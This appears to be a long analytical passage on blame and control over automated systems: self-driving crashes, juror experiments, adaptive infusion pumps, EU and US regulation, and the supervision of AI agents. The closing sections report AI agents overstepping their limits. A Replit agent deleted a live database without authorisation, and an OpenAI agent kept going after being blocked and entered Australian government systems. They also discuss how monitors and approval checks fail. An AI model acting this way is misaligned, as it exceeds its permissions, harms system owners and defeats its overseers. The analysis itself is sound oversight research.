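On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and it did not correctly predict her path. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

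The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay at that point to prevent needless braking, so the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber disabled it whenever its software was driving.

Vasquez had looked down towards her phone repeatedly during the trip and for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about the boredom of watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

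In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case is a mixed example of Elish's moral crumple zone. Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, which was her job, but Uber could also have prevented it, by several cheaper and more reliable means. Criminal law handles these two failures differently. A prosecutor can show a jury a video of one person looking down, but to convict a company he may have to find a crime in a series of decisions by engineers and managers who were not in the car. Uber did settle with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In the Key Largo case a jury ordered the company to pay damages, whereas in Tempe a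 court convicted the person at the wheel of a crime over a failure that Uber had also helped to cause.

### A driver who pressed the pedal to the floor

A third crash shows how quickly people can treat a finding about who had control as a finding about who is to blame. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house at more than 70 miles an hour, killing a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that he had engaged the software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). But the car's data showed that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

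The board has not yet determined the probable cause, but The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* summarised the report as finding that the driver, not the software, had caused the crash. That may well be right, but the same article says he told police he had passed out. If that is true, his foot set the car's speed without his control, and he would deserve much less blame. If it is false, the case is simpler than Key Largo, where Autopilot was still steering and the driver had pressed the pedal only partway. The car's data can show how far the pedal moved, but not whether he meant to press it.

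### Experiments on blame when driver and car both err

Real cases differ in too many ways to show why people blame one party more than another, but experimenters can change one fact at a time. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either driver could be a human or a machine.

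In one kind of story, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver wrongly took over and hit a pedestrian. Only the second driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. In the other kind, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. When one was a human and the other a machine, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient with defective automation, and suggested that national safety rules might work better than lawsuits.

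The Key Largo crash resembles the second kind of story, since the driver controlled the speed and the car failed to intervene. The jury assigned the driver 67% of the blame, which fits that pattern, although nobody knows how much it would have assigned to a human passenger who saw the Tahoe and said nothing.

In a later study, *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human-Automation Cooperation* (2022), Peng Liu and Yong Du described crashes with a single cause and found that people blamed the automation and its makers more than they blamed a human who had caused the same crash. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed both human drivers and automated cars less in situations that were harder to handle, but blamed the automated cars more overall. So people are not generally reluctant to blame machines, and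 the leniency that Awad and colleagues found may appear only when a human is also at fault.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a driver had to take over suddenly from failing automation. Participants recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but they still put most of the blame on the driver. So explaining that a supervisor had little real control may not be enough to stop people from blaming the supervisor.

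### Mock jurors and the radiologist

Medicine offers a different test, because a doctor usually has time to consider the machine's findings. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer on a scan. The researchers varied an AI system's finding on the same scan and asked the jurors whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share of jurors who sided with the patient.

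| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and its all-clears are rarely wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but many of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake on an equally difficult scan in every version, but the mistake seemed easier to avoid in some versions than in others. It looked avoidable when the radiologist had dismissed an AI alarm. When a very reliable system had also missed the problem, the scan looked hard to read. Information about false alarms gave the radiologist a reason for ignoring the alarm, though it helped much less in the cancer case.

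These jurors responded to evidence about prevention, but the radiologist was the only defendant, so the study can't show whether they would have shifted any blame to the hospital or the software company. They also decided alone after reading a short account of the case, whereas real jurors hear witnesses from both sides and then deliberate together.

In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected AI advice on a treatment that then harmed the patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors did not get a similar benefit from rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

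Both studies suggest that a doctor who overrules software takes a legal risk that a doctor who follows it may avoid. This is a problem if doctors are expected to catch the software's errors. Suppose a radiologist rightly dismisses ninety-nine false alarms, then wrongly dismisses a real one. She gets no credit in court for the ninety-nine, and the patient's lawyer can show the jury a record of her overruling the software. The easiest way for her to protect herself is to order more tests whenever the software raises an alarm, even when she thinks it is wrong.

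### How responsible people feel, and how responsible they look

Jurors judge other people's responsibility, but Douer and Meyer have also tested how responsible people feel when they work with automation themselves. *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021) reports two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with help from systems of different quality. Douer and Meyer compared the human share their model predicted with the share each person really had, and with how responsible the person felt.

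The three agreed closely. People with a much better machine generally relied on it more, contributed less and felt less responsible. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had an excellent system. They overruled it too often, and so took on more responsibility than would have given the best results.

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), Douer and Meyer studied pairs in which one person did a task with an automated aid while the other watched. The two gave similar estimates of how good the person and the system were. But those doing the task tended to blame bad outcomes on the system's limits rather than their own, while the observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when they judged the person's responsibility. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may blame employees for bad results even when the employees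 were right to trust the system.

### The nearest person, or whoever could have prevented it?

These findings may mean that people blame whichever human was closest to the accident, or that they look for whoever could have prevented the harm, which is often the same person but can also be a company.

| Finding | Nearest person | Whoever could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Key Largo: 67% to the driver | Fits | Fits, since he had about 11 seconds |
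| Key Largo: 33% and punitive damages to Tesla | Hard to explain | Fits |
| Tempe: charges against the operator only | Fits | Fits only in part, since Uber could have prevented the death too |
| Awad and colleagues: people blame whoever made the only mistake | Hard to explain when that is the machine | Fits |
| Awad and colleagues: the machine gets less blame when both err | Fits | Hard to explain |
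| Beckers and colleagues: drivers get most of the blame despite reduced ability | Fits | Hard to explain |
| Bernstein and colleagues: an ignored alarm increases blame | Does not test it | Fits |

Neither reading covers everything. A narrower claim fits better: people do ask who could have prevented the harm, but they compare the operator with an ideal one who never stops paying attention. By that standard, McGee and Vasquez could easily have prevented the deaths, and so could the drivers in Beckers and colleagues' study. Experiments on attention suggest that many ordinary people in their place would eventually have looked away too. If operators were judged against ordinary people instead, the companies that relied on constant attention would carry more of the blame.

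A company's chance to prevent the harm is also less obvious than the driver's. It is easy to picture McGee looking up from the floor, but showing that Tesla could have locked him out after his third strikeout takes documents and expert witnesses. The Key Largo jury saw such evidence for three weeks, while participants in an experiment may read only a paragraph describing a crash. This could explain why the jury punished Tesla heavily when the experiments suggest that people treat the machine leniently.

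Tesla argues instead that the plaintiffs' lawyers turned the jury against it with evidence about Elon Musk's boasts, other accidents and the company's handling of the crash data. If it is right, the punitive award reflects anger at how Tesla behaved before and after the crash, and is weak evidence of how jurors think about control. One verdict isn't enough to show which explanation is right, especially as Tesla has settled many similar cases or had them dismissed before trial.

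A better test would use mock juries that deliberate together and can divide the blame between a driver and a manufacturer. Every jury would hear about the same crash, but some would be told that the driver had eleven seconds to react and others that he had half a second. Separately, some would be told that the manufacturer had rejected a cheap fix and others that no fix existed. If people blame the nearest person, the driver's share should stay high even when he had half a second and the manufacturer had rejected a fix. If they care about prevention, most of the blame in that case should move to the manufacturer. Some juries should also hear an expert explain how long ordinary people can watch a reliable machine. If that testimony lowers the driver's share, jurors had been holding him to an ideal standard because they didn't know the limits of ordinary attention.

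## Who is in control of a system that changes after release?

To decide who could have prevented an accident, a jury has to know how the machine behaved at the time and what people could have known about it. Both are harder to establish for an adaptive system, whose behaviour changes after release through learning or updates. Suppose the pump's manufacturer now retrains the software every month on records from the hospital's own patients. A nurse who learned in May how the pump treats shallow breathing may be supervising different software in June, although the screen and buttons look the same.

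### Three ways a pump can change

Software can learn in use, adjusting itself after each patient without anyone checking the result. It can also change because the manufacturer sends an update. Monthly retraining is a change of this second kind, since the manufacturer collects the records, trains a new version and installs it, and that version stays fixed until the next month. The software can also stay the same while its surroundings change, for example because the hospital starts doing a different kind of surgery.

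In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described software whose environment changed after release. The University of Michigan's hospital used it to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital had to switch it off because Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients and the software was raising false alarms.

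| Kind of change | The nurse's knowledge | The manufacturer's tests | The human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in use | Goes out of date gradually, with no notice | Covered the starting version and the method of learning, but not the version now on the ward | May never settle |
| Update from the manufacturer | Can go out of date overnight, though a notice can warn her | Can cover each version before release | Has to be calculated again for each version |
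| Changed environment | She may notice that the patients are different, but not how the software will treat them | Still describe the software, but on patients unlike these | Can change although the software has not |

Douer and Meyer's measure of the human share assumes a stable system, so combining records from different versions can produce a meaningless figure. In the earlier example, the nurse's share was 0.72 when she agreed with 80% of the software's verdicts and 0.08 when she agreed with 99%. If the first rate held in May and the second in June, after a retraining, a hospital that pooled the two equally busy months would find 89.5% agreement and a share of about 0.48, which is wrong for both months. Tests of the nurses also go out of date, so a hospital that planted 60 faults in May to see whether the nurses caught them would have to plant another 60 in June.

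### When software learns from its own doses

Retraining can also make a small error grow. Suppose the pump acts unless someone stops it, and the manufacturer's training program treats every dose that no nurse stopped as one the nurses approved. Patients' complaints of pain are in the records, but many spells of shallow breathing are not, so each month's data push the dose up by another 0.1 millilitres an hour. The excess from earlier months stays in the records as well, apart from whatever the nurses corrected. If c is the fraction they correct, then after each retraining

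new excess = (1 − c) × old excess + 0.1

If the nurses correct half of the excess, it levels off at 0.2 millilitres an hour. If they correct only 5%, it reaches about 0.9 after a year and keeps rising towards 2, in patients who should be getting 2 or 3 in total. Nurses too busy to correct the dose would be training the pump to give overdoses, without knowing that the manufacturer was using their lack of corrections as data.

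### Freezing, limiting, monitoring and rolling back

The simplest remedy is to freeze the software, so that test results and the nurse's experience stay relevant for longer. But freezing also preserves any faults, and it would not have helped in Michigan, where the patients had changed. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) discusses a similar difficulty with AI Clinician, software that advises doctors on treating sepsis with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors have gradually been moving from fluids towards the drugs, and new diseases and treatments also change what is best, but frozen software would keep giving advice based on older practice.

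One compromise is to let the software change only within limits that someone approved beforehand. The manufacturer might allow retraining to adjust how quickly the pump raises a dose, but not the maximum rate. It could also add a fixed rule, outside the part that learns, that stops the drug when breathing falls below eight breaths a minute. That rule would still work after a bad retraining, as long as the breathing sensor worked. Burton and colleagues describe a similar approach among carmakers, who confine machine learning to narrow tasks and add separate checks. This requires extra components and reduces what the car can do.

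The manufacturer also has to test every new version. To be 95% confident that fewer than one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, it needs about 3,000 representative test cases without a dangerous proposal (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The software can process old patient records quickly, but the records can't show how a patient would have reacted to a different dose. AI Clinician's developers had this problem. They estimated the value of its advice from records of what doctors had done, because trying it on patients could have harmed them.

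Monitoring after release can catch what the tests missed, but only if there is enough data. Suppose dangerously slow breathing normally occurs on 2 of every 1,000 patient-nights, and the June version raises this to 4. A hospital with 500 patient-nights a month would expect two cases instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A manufacturer that supplied the same version to 100 such hospitals would expect 200 cases instead of 100 and could hardly miss the difference, provided the hospitals reported their cases.

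The manufacturer is therefore much better placed than a nurse to detect a bad update. It loses much of this advantage if it trains a separate version for each hospital, because a fault may exist in only one version. A locally trained version may suit a hospital's patients better, but it leaves everyone with less evidence about whether the pump is safe.

If monitoring reveals a problem, the manufacturer can roll back the software by reinstalling the May version. It must also leave June's doses out of July's training data, or the fault may return. And somebody has to tell the nurse, or the rollback will be another change she doesn't know about.

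### The AI Act: is it still the system that was assessed?

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, the provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", so lawmakers had to decide how much a system can change before it needs another assessment.

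Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. It is debatable whether a pump that changes only once a month "continues to learn", but this may not matter much, because the general definition already excludes changes that the provider planned in the original assessment.

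Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later relies on. Providers must also take measures against any loops that remain. Treating nurses' silence as approval would be hard to defend under this rule.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. But these rules, like the Act's oversight duties, will not apply to the pump until August 2028.

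### The Product Liability Directive: who could still change it?

The AI Act does not determine who compensates an injured patient. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. It treats software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as a product.

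Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The Directive removes this defence if the defect is due to software, including updates, and the software is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises updates, or is able to supply them. As with an employer's right to give directions, this ability counts even if the manufacturer never uses it. The manufacturer also loses the defence if the defect is due to a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe, so it can't keep the defence simply by leaving the software unchanged.

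Under the European Union's Directive, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. According to the preamble, people may expect manufacturers to design software that prevents dangerous behaviour. A manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should therefore remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The patient still has to prove a defect, his injury and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. He does not have to explain how the software works. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

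The manufacturer still escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it released the product, or while the product was under its control. If the manufacturer keeps updating a pump, that period continues, so it has to keep up with new research. Countries may keep existing rules that exclude this defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product.

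The Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but each country must put it into national law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, and found no significant progress in 13 countries. That count leaves out Germany, which published its law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as a software supplier.

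A pump sold before the starting date generally remains under the old rules, but the preamble treats a product as newly released when an update or continued learning substantially modifies it. So a later modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

### American change control plans: did the manufacturer follow the plan?

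The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a manufacturer to submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. A manufacturer that retrained its pump every month might have to apply twelve times a year. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) offers an alternative for devices that use AI.

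The manufacturer submits a plan with its application to sell the device. Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again, though the guidance explains when a change still needs a new application, as Mondaq reports.

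For the pump, a plan might allow monthly retraining on hospital records but forbid any change to the maximum rate. It might also require each version to detect at least 98% of dangerous slowdowns in a set of cases that the manufacturer never uses for training. The regulator would then indirectly control versions that did not exist when it authorised the plan. This control is only as good as the tests in the plan. If all the test cases came from daytime patients, a version that was dangerous at night could pass every month.

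### One bad retraining under all three sets of rules

Suppose it is June 2029, and both European laws apply to the pump. The manufacturer retrains it on May's records, counting every dose that nurses didn't stop as approved. The new version passes its tests, which measure average accuracy, but it raises doses faster at night, when nurses stop fewer of them. On 10 June a patient's breathing slows while the nurse is helping someone else, and the patient suffers lasting injury. The next table shows how each set of rules would treat the retraining.

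| Rules | The manufacturer had planned this kind of retraining | It had not | The hospital's own engineers did the retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | No new assessment, but the manufacturer may have broken the rule on feedback loops | New assessment if the change affects compliance or purpose | The hospital becomes the provider if the modification is substantial |
| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer pays if the pump was defective | The same | The hospital may count as the manufacturer if the modification is substantial and outside the original manufacturer's control |
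| FDA change control plan (for the same pump in America) | No new application if the manufacturer followed the authorised plan | New application if the change could significantly affect safety | The manufacturer's plan does not authorise it |

A manufacturer that followed an approved plan might therefore need no further permission for the June version and still have to pay the European patient. This may be fair even though the company did what regulators asked, because they approved a method of retraining and its result injured the patient. The manufacturer can also insure against such injuries and include the cost in the pump's price, while the patient can do neither. The Directive exempts a manufacturer whose product is defective because it complied with a legal requirement, but that exemption probably wouldn't help here, since the plan allowed the retraining without requiring it.

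The Directive also makes the nurse's mistakes matter less to the patient's compensation. In the Key Largo case, the driver's 67% share of the fault reduced the compensatory damages Tesla owed. Under the Directive, a manufacturer owes an injured patient the same amount even if a third party, such as a nurse, also failed to act. The manufacturer may still try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

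### Matthias's responsibility gap

These laws determine who needs permission and who pays, but not whether anyone deserves blame for what a machine has taught itself to do. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that in some cases nobody does. In one of its examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building. The manufacturer also could not have prevented every such error, because the lift learns by trial and error.

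His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. Its surroundings shape a machine that learns in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. Often nobody can supervise the machine effectively either, because it is too fast or has more information than any person.
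4. Therefore nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
6. Therefore there will be harms for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias applies this conclusion to both moral blame and legal liability, and mostly does not distinguish between them. He expects the gap to keep widening as people use more learning machines.

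### Did the people who released it accept the risk?

Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings about their dangers, but he calls this "a different point". Some of his critics think it is close to the main point. People who choose to release a machine they know is unpredictable can be held responsible for that choice, just as a drunk driver's responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision.

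Peter Königs made a version of this reply in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?* (2022). He argued that if people are responsible for risks they knowingly take, it is unclear when a responsibility gap would arise. He also questioned whether such gaps would do much harm. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He described responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as blaming people and asking them to explain themselves, and argued that these practices can adapt to new technology.

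The reply works well against the pump's manufacturer. Its engineers did not predict the dose on 10 June or this patient's injury, but they can be blamed for choosing to count silence as approval, because they could have worked out that this would raise doses on busy nights.

It works less well if everyone was careful. Suppose the manufacturer had tested the pump thoroughly and warned hospitals about the remaining risk, and the pump relieved a great deal of pain. The manufacturer knowingly took a reasonable risk, and it would be harsh to blame it for a rare injury that nobody could have foreseen. So a gap in blame can exist, but it is a familiar kind, since doctors accept similar risks whenever they prescribe a drug with rare side effects. Matthias himself describes a similar gap with a machine that does not learn. A technician on Earth loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm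 and a 20-minute radio delay. Matthias writes that nobody is responsible for the loss and that society shares the cost.

### More than one gap, and gaps that may be welcome

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that Matthias had described only one of four responsibility gaps. They called his a culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain to those affected why they acted as they did. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get such explanations from officials. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system don't know they have a duty to prevent harm, or can't fulfil it.

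These gaps need different remedies. A record of each retraining would help the manufacturer explain the June version to the patient, even if no one was to blame for it. Naming an engineer who must approve every version would help close the active responsibility gap, if the engineer had the time and authority to refuse. Even with both remedies, no one would be to blame if everyone had acted reasonably.

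John Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, such as when two patients need the last intensive care bed. The person who chooses may feel guilty for years. Handing the choice to a machine could spare people some of that guilt, although Danaher accepts that delegation also has drawbacks.

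His argument applies to few of the pump's decisions. Raising a dose because nobody stopped the last one is a mistake rather than a tragic choice. Even in the case of the intensive care bed, somebody has to decide which patients the software should favour, so delegation may only mean that people make the difficult choice earlier. That may still be kinder, because a committee can make the choice in advance instead of leaving it to one doctor at four in the morning.

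### Moral gaps and liability gaps

Burton and colleagues separate two questions that Matthias treats together. They use "responsibility gap" only for moral blame. A liability gap arises when the victim has to bear the loss because the normal conditions for making someone else pay are missing. Either gap can exist without the other. The careful manufacturer may deserve no blame and still have to compensate the patient. If a careless manufacturer is bankrupt, the patient may go uncompensated even though the manufacturer deserves blame.

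Burton and colleagues illustrate the liability gap with English law. A hospital has to pay if a doctor it employs carelessly gives a patient with sepsis the wrong treatment, but if software makes the same mistake, there is no careless employee. The patient has to show that the hospital itself was careless or find a claim against the manufacturer. A hospital can therefore reduce its legal risk at its patients' expense by replacing staff with machines. They propose a principle of "tech neutrality" so that the law does not reward this choice.

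In England, claims against the manufacturer do not close the responsibility gap. Under a 1987 Act, a manufacturer can escape liability if the defect arose after it supplied the product, and Burton and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to prove that a learned fault was there from the start. It is also doubtful whether software counts as a product under the Act unless it comes on a physical medium. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI as products, but this is not yet law (The Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026).

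The Product Liability Directive closes much of this gap in the EU, but only for claims about defective products. A patient who wants to sue the hospital for using the pump carelessly must generally rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help with such claims but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Italy has adopted rules of its own. Since September 2026, its courts can presume that an AI system caused a harm unless the defendant proves otherwise, and victims can claim directly from the defendant's insurer (Mondaq, *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*).

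To narrow the moral gap, Burton and colleagues suggest that technical, medical and legal experts discuss difficult cases while a system is still being designed. The experts would compare their judgements about these cases with their general principles, and revise both until the two are consistent. This would help the manufacturer better understand what it wants the system to do. But Burton and colleagues admit that the method does not cover harms caused by events after the design stage. For the retrained pump, the experts would have to meet again whenever the data raised a new question.

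### Which step fails?

Matthias's first step is plausible for blame but fails for liability. The law often requires employers, keepers and manufacturers to pay for harms they could not have prevented, for good reasons. His conclusion therefore does not extend to compensation, although legislators may have to change old rules to ensure that somebody pays.

The second step is true of a pump that learns in use, but much weaker for one that is retrained monthly, because the manufacturer can test each fixed version before installing it. The fifth step presents too stark a choice, because a country can ban pumps that learn in use and still allow frozen software or planned updates, as regulators now do.

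When applied to blame, the argument is weakest at its fourth step. Someone who can't predict a machine's particular actions may still have a good deal of control over the risk. The pump's manufacturer decides whether the pump learns, from which data and within what limits, and it can withdraw a bad version. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors, but people can be responsible without such a guarantee. A hospital that knows its pump gives one dangerous dose in 10,000 can decide whether that rate is acceptable and how closely a nurse should watch the pump.

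A narrower claim still holds, that a learning machine will sometimes cause harm even though everyone involved took reasonable care. Manufacturers may be tempted to make this claim cover more cases by learning as little as possible about their own products. A company that trains a separate version of its pump for every hospital and never compares the results could truthfully say that it did not know one version was dangerous. But Burton and colleagues note that negligent ignorance does not excuse anyone, and this company would be ignorant because of how it chose to train and monitor its pumps.

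## Who is in control when an AI agent chooses its own steps?

The pump does only one job, however often the manufacturer retrains it. It can choose a bad dose, but it can't email a supplier or order a drug. An AI agent has a goal and a set of tools, and it works out the steps itself. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to make sure the ward doesn't run out of painkiller over the weekend, and lets it read the stock records, write to suppliers and spend up to £2,000. The agent might reorder from the usual supplier, find a cheaper one or ask another ward for spare stock. If someone has also given it access to the pumps, it might work out that the stock will last longer if every patient gets a lower dose.

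The hospital's staff don't want that, but they didn't rule it out. In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, says much of what people call autonomy is agents filling in the blanks that people leave. The hospital decides the goal and the permissions, and influences the means only through them. The agent may change its plan when it meets an obstacle.

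### Four ways to supervise an agent

A pharmacist who is responsible for the stock agent could supervise it in four ways.

| Mode of control | What the pharmacist does | How she can lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Approves every email and order before the agent sends it | She stops reading them |
| Approving a plan | Approves a list of steps, which the agent then carries out | The agent meets an obstacle and departs from the plan |
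| Setting limits and watching | Sets the permissions and the spending cap, and can stop the agent | The agent acts faster than she can follow, or the limits leave something out |
| Reviewing results | Checks what the agent has done when it finishes | The agent has already done something that nobody can undo |

She can also combine them, for example by letting the agent search freely but approving every payment herself. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends a check before any irreversible action. It cites a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database without authorisation.

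They also calculate how far apart the checks can be. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, provided that it got all the earlier ones right, it gets L steps in a row right with probability p^L. If the pharmacist wants that probability to be at least τ, the longest run she can allow between checks is

L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and its user wants at least a 50% chance that every step is right when she checks, she can let it take 13 steps between checks. If she wants a 90% chance, she has to check after every second step.

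The calculation also depends on how well she checks. In a task of 100 steps with eight checks, if she corrects 99% of the errors she is shown, the chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most about 4%. If she corrects 60%, the chance could be as high as 82%. That 60% is close to the proportion of events that students in Skitka and colleagues' flying task noticed when their reliable computer aid did not flag them.

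The pharmacist also needs information from outside the agent. Li and colleagues prove that a monitor that reads only a system's own record can't always tell whether the system has kept to its goal, because a run that kept to the goal and one that didn't can leave identical records. The agent's log might read "order confirmed" whether or not the supplier has received the order, so the pharmacist has to ask the supplier. Degioanni similarly wants overseers to use records that the agent can't alter rather than rely on its own reports.

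### How often do people just approve?

Much of the available data comes from the agents' developers. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of the actions the agent asks permission for. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. Anthropic was also introducing a feature that reduces the number of requests, so it had a reason to present them as a formality.

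A second Anthropic report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

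This is plausible, and it would be better than approving everything by habit. But people who no longer approve each action have more reason to interrupt, and the count does not show whether they interrupted at the right moments. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

The new feature hands many of the approvals to a second AI model. Anthropic tested this model on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17%. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told US senators that the speed and volume of agents' work often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). If Li and colleagues are right, a second model that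 reads the same record as the first can share its blind spots.

Jieyu Zhou and colleagues looked for a compromise in *When Should Users Check?*, a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They watched eight people supervise agents and saw a pattern of checking, finding the error, correcting it and redoing the work. They used this pattern to build a model that places checks where those checks should save the most time. They then had 48 people supervise agents both with these intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the time needed by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

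The model minimises lost time, which makes sense when a mistake only means redoing the work. If the stock agent lowers a patient's dose, nobody can undo the effect on the patient that night, so the pharmacist needs to check the change beforehand, even if checking wastes time on most days.

### An agent in a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending gained entry to Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and accessed three other government systems. According to Live Science, the agent had been blocked while looking for information but kept going. The reporting service holds aggregate statistics on medicines and on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Individual claims and payments are in separate systems.

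Whoever set the task had authorised research, but only the Australian government could authorise entry to the portal. An agent can therefore stay within what its user would accept and still go beyond what a website's owner allows.

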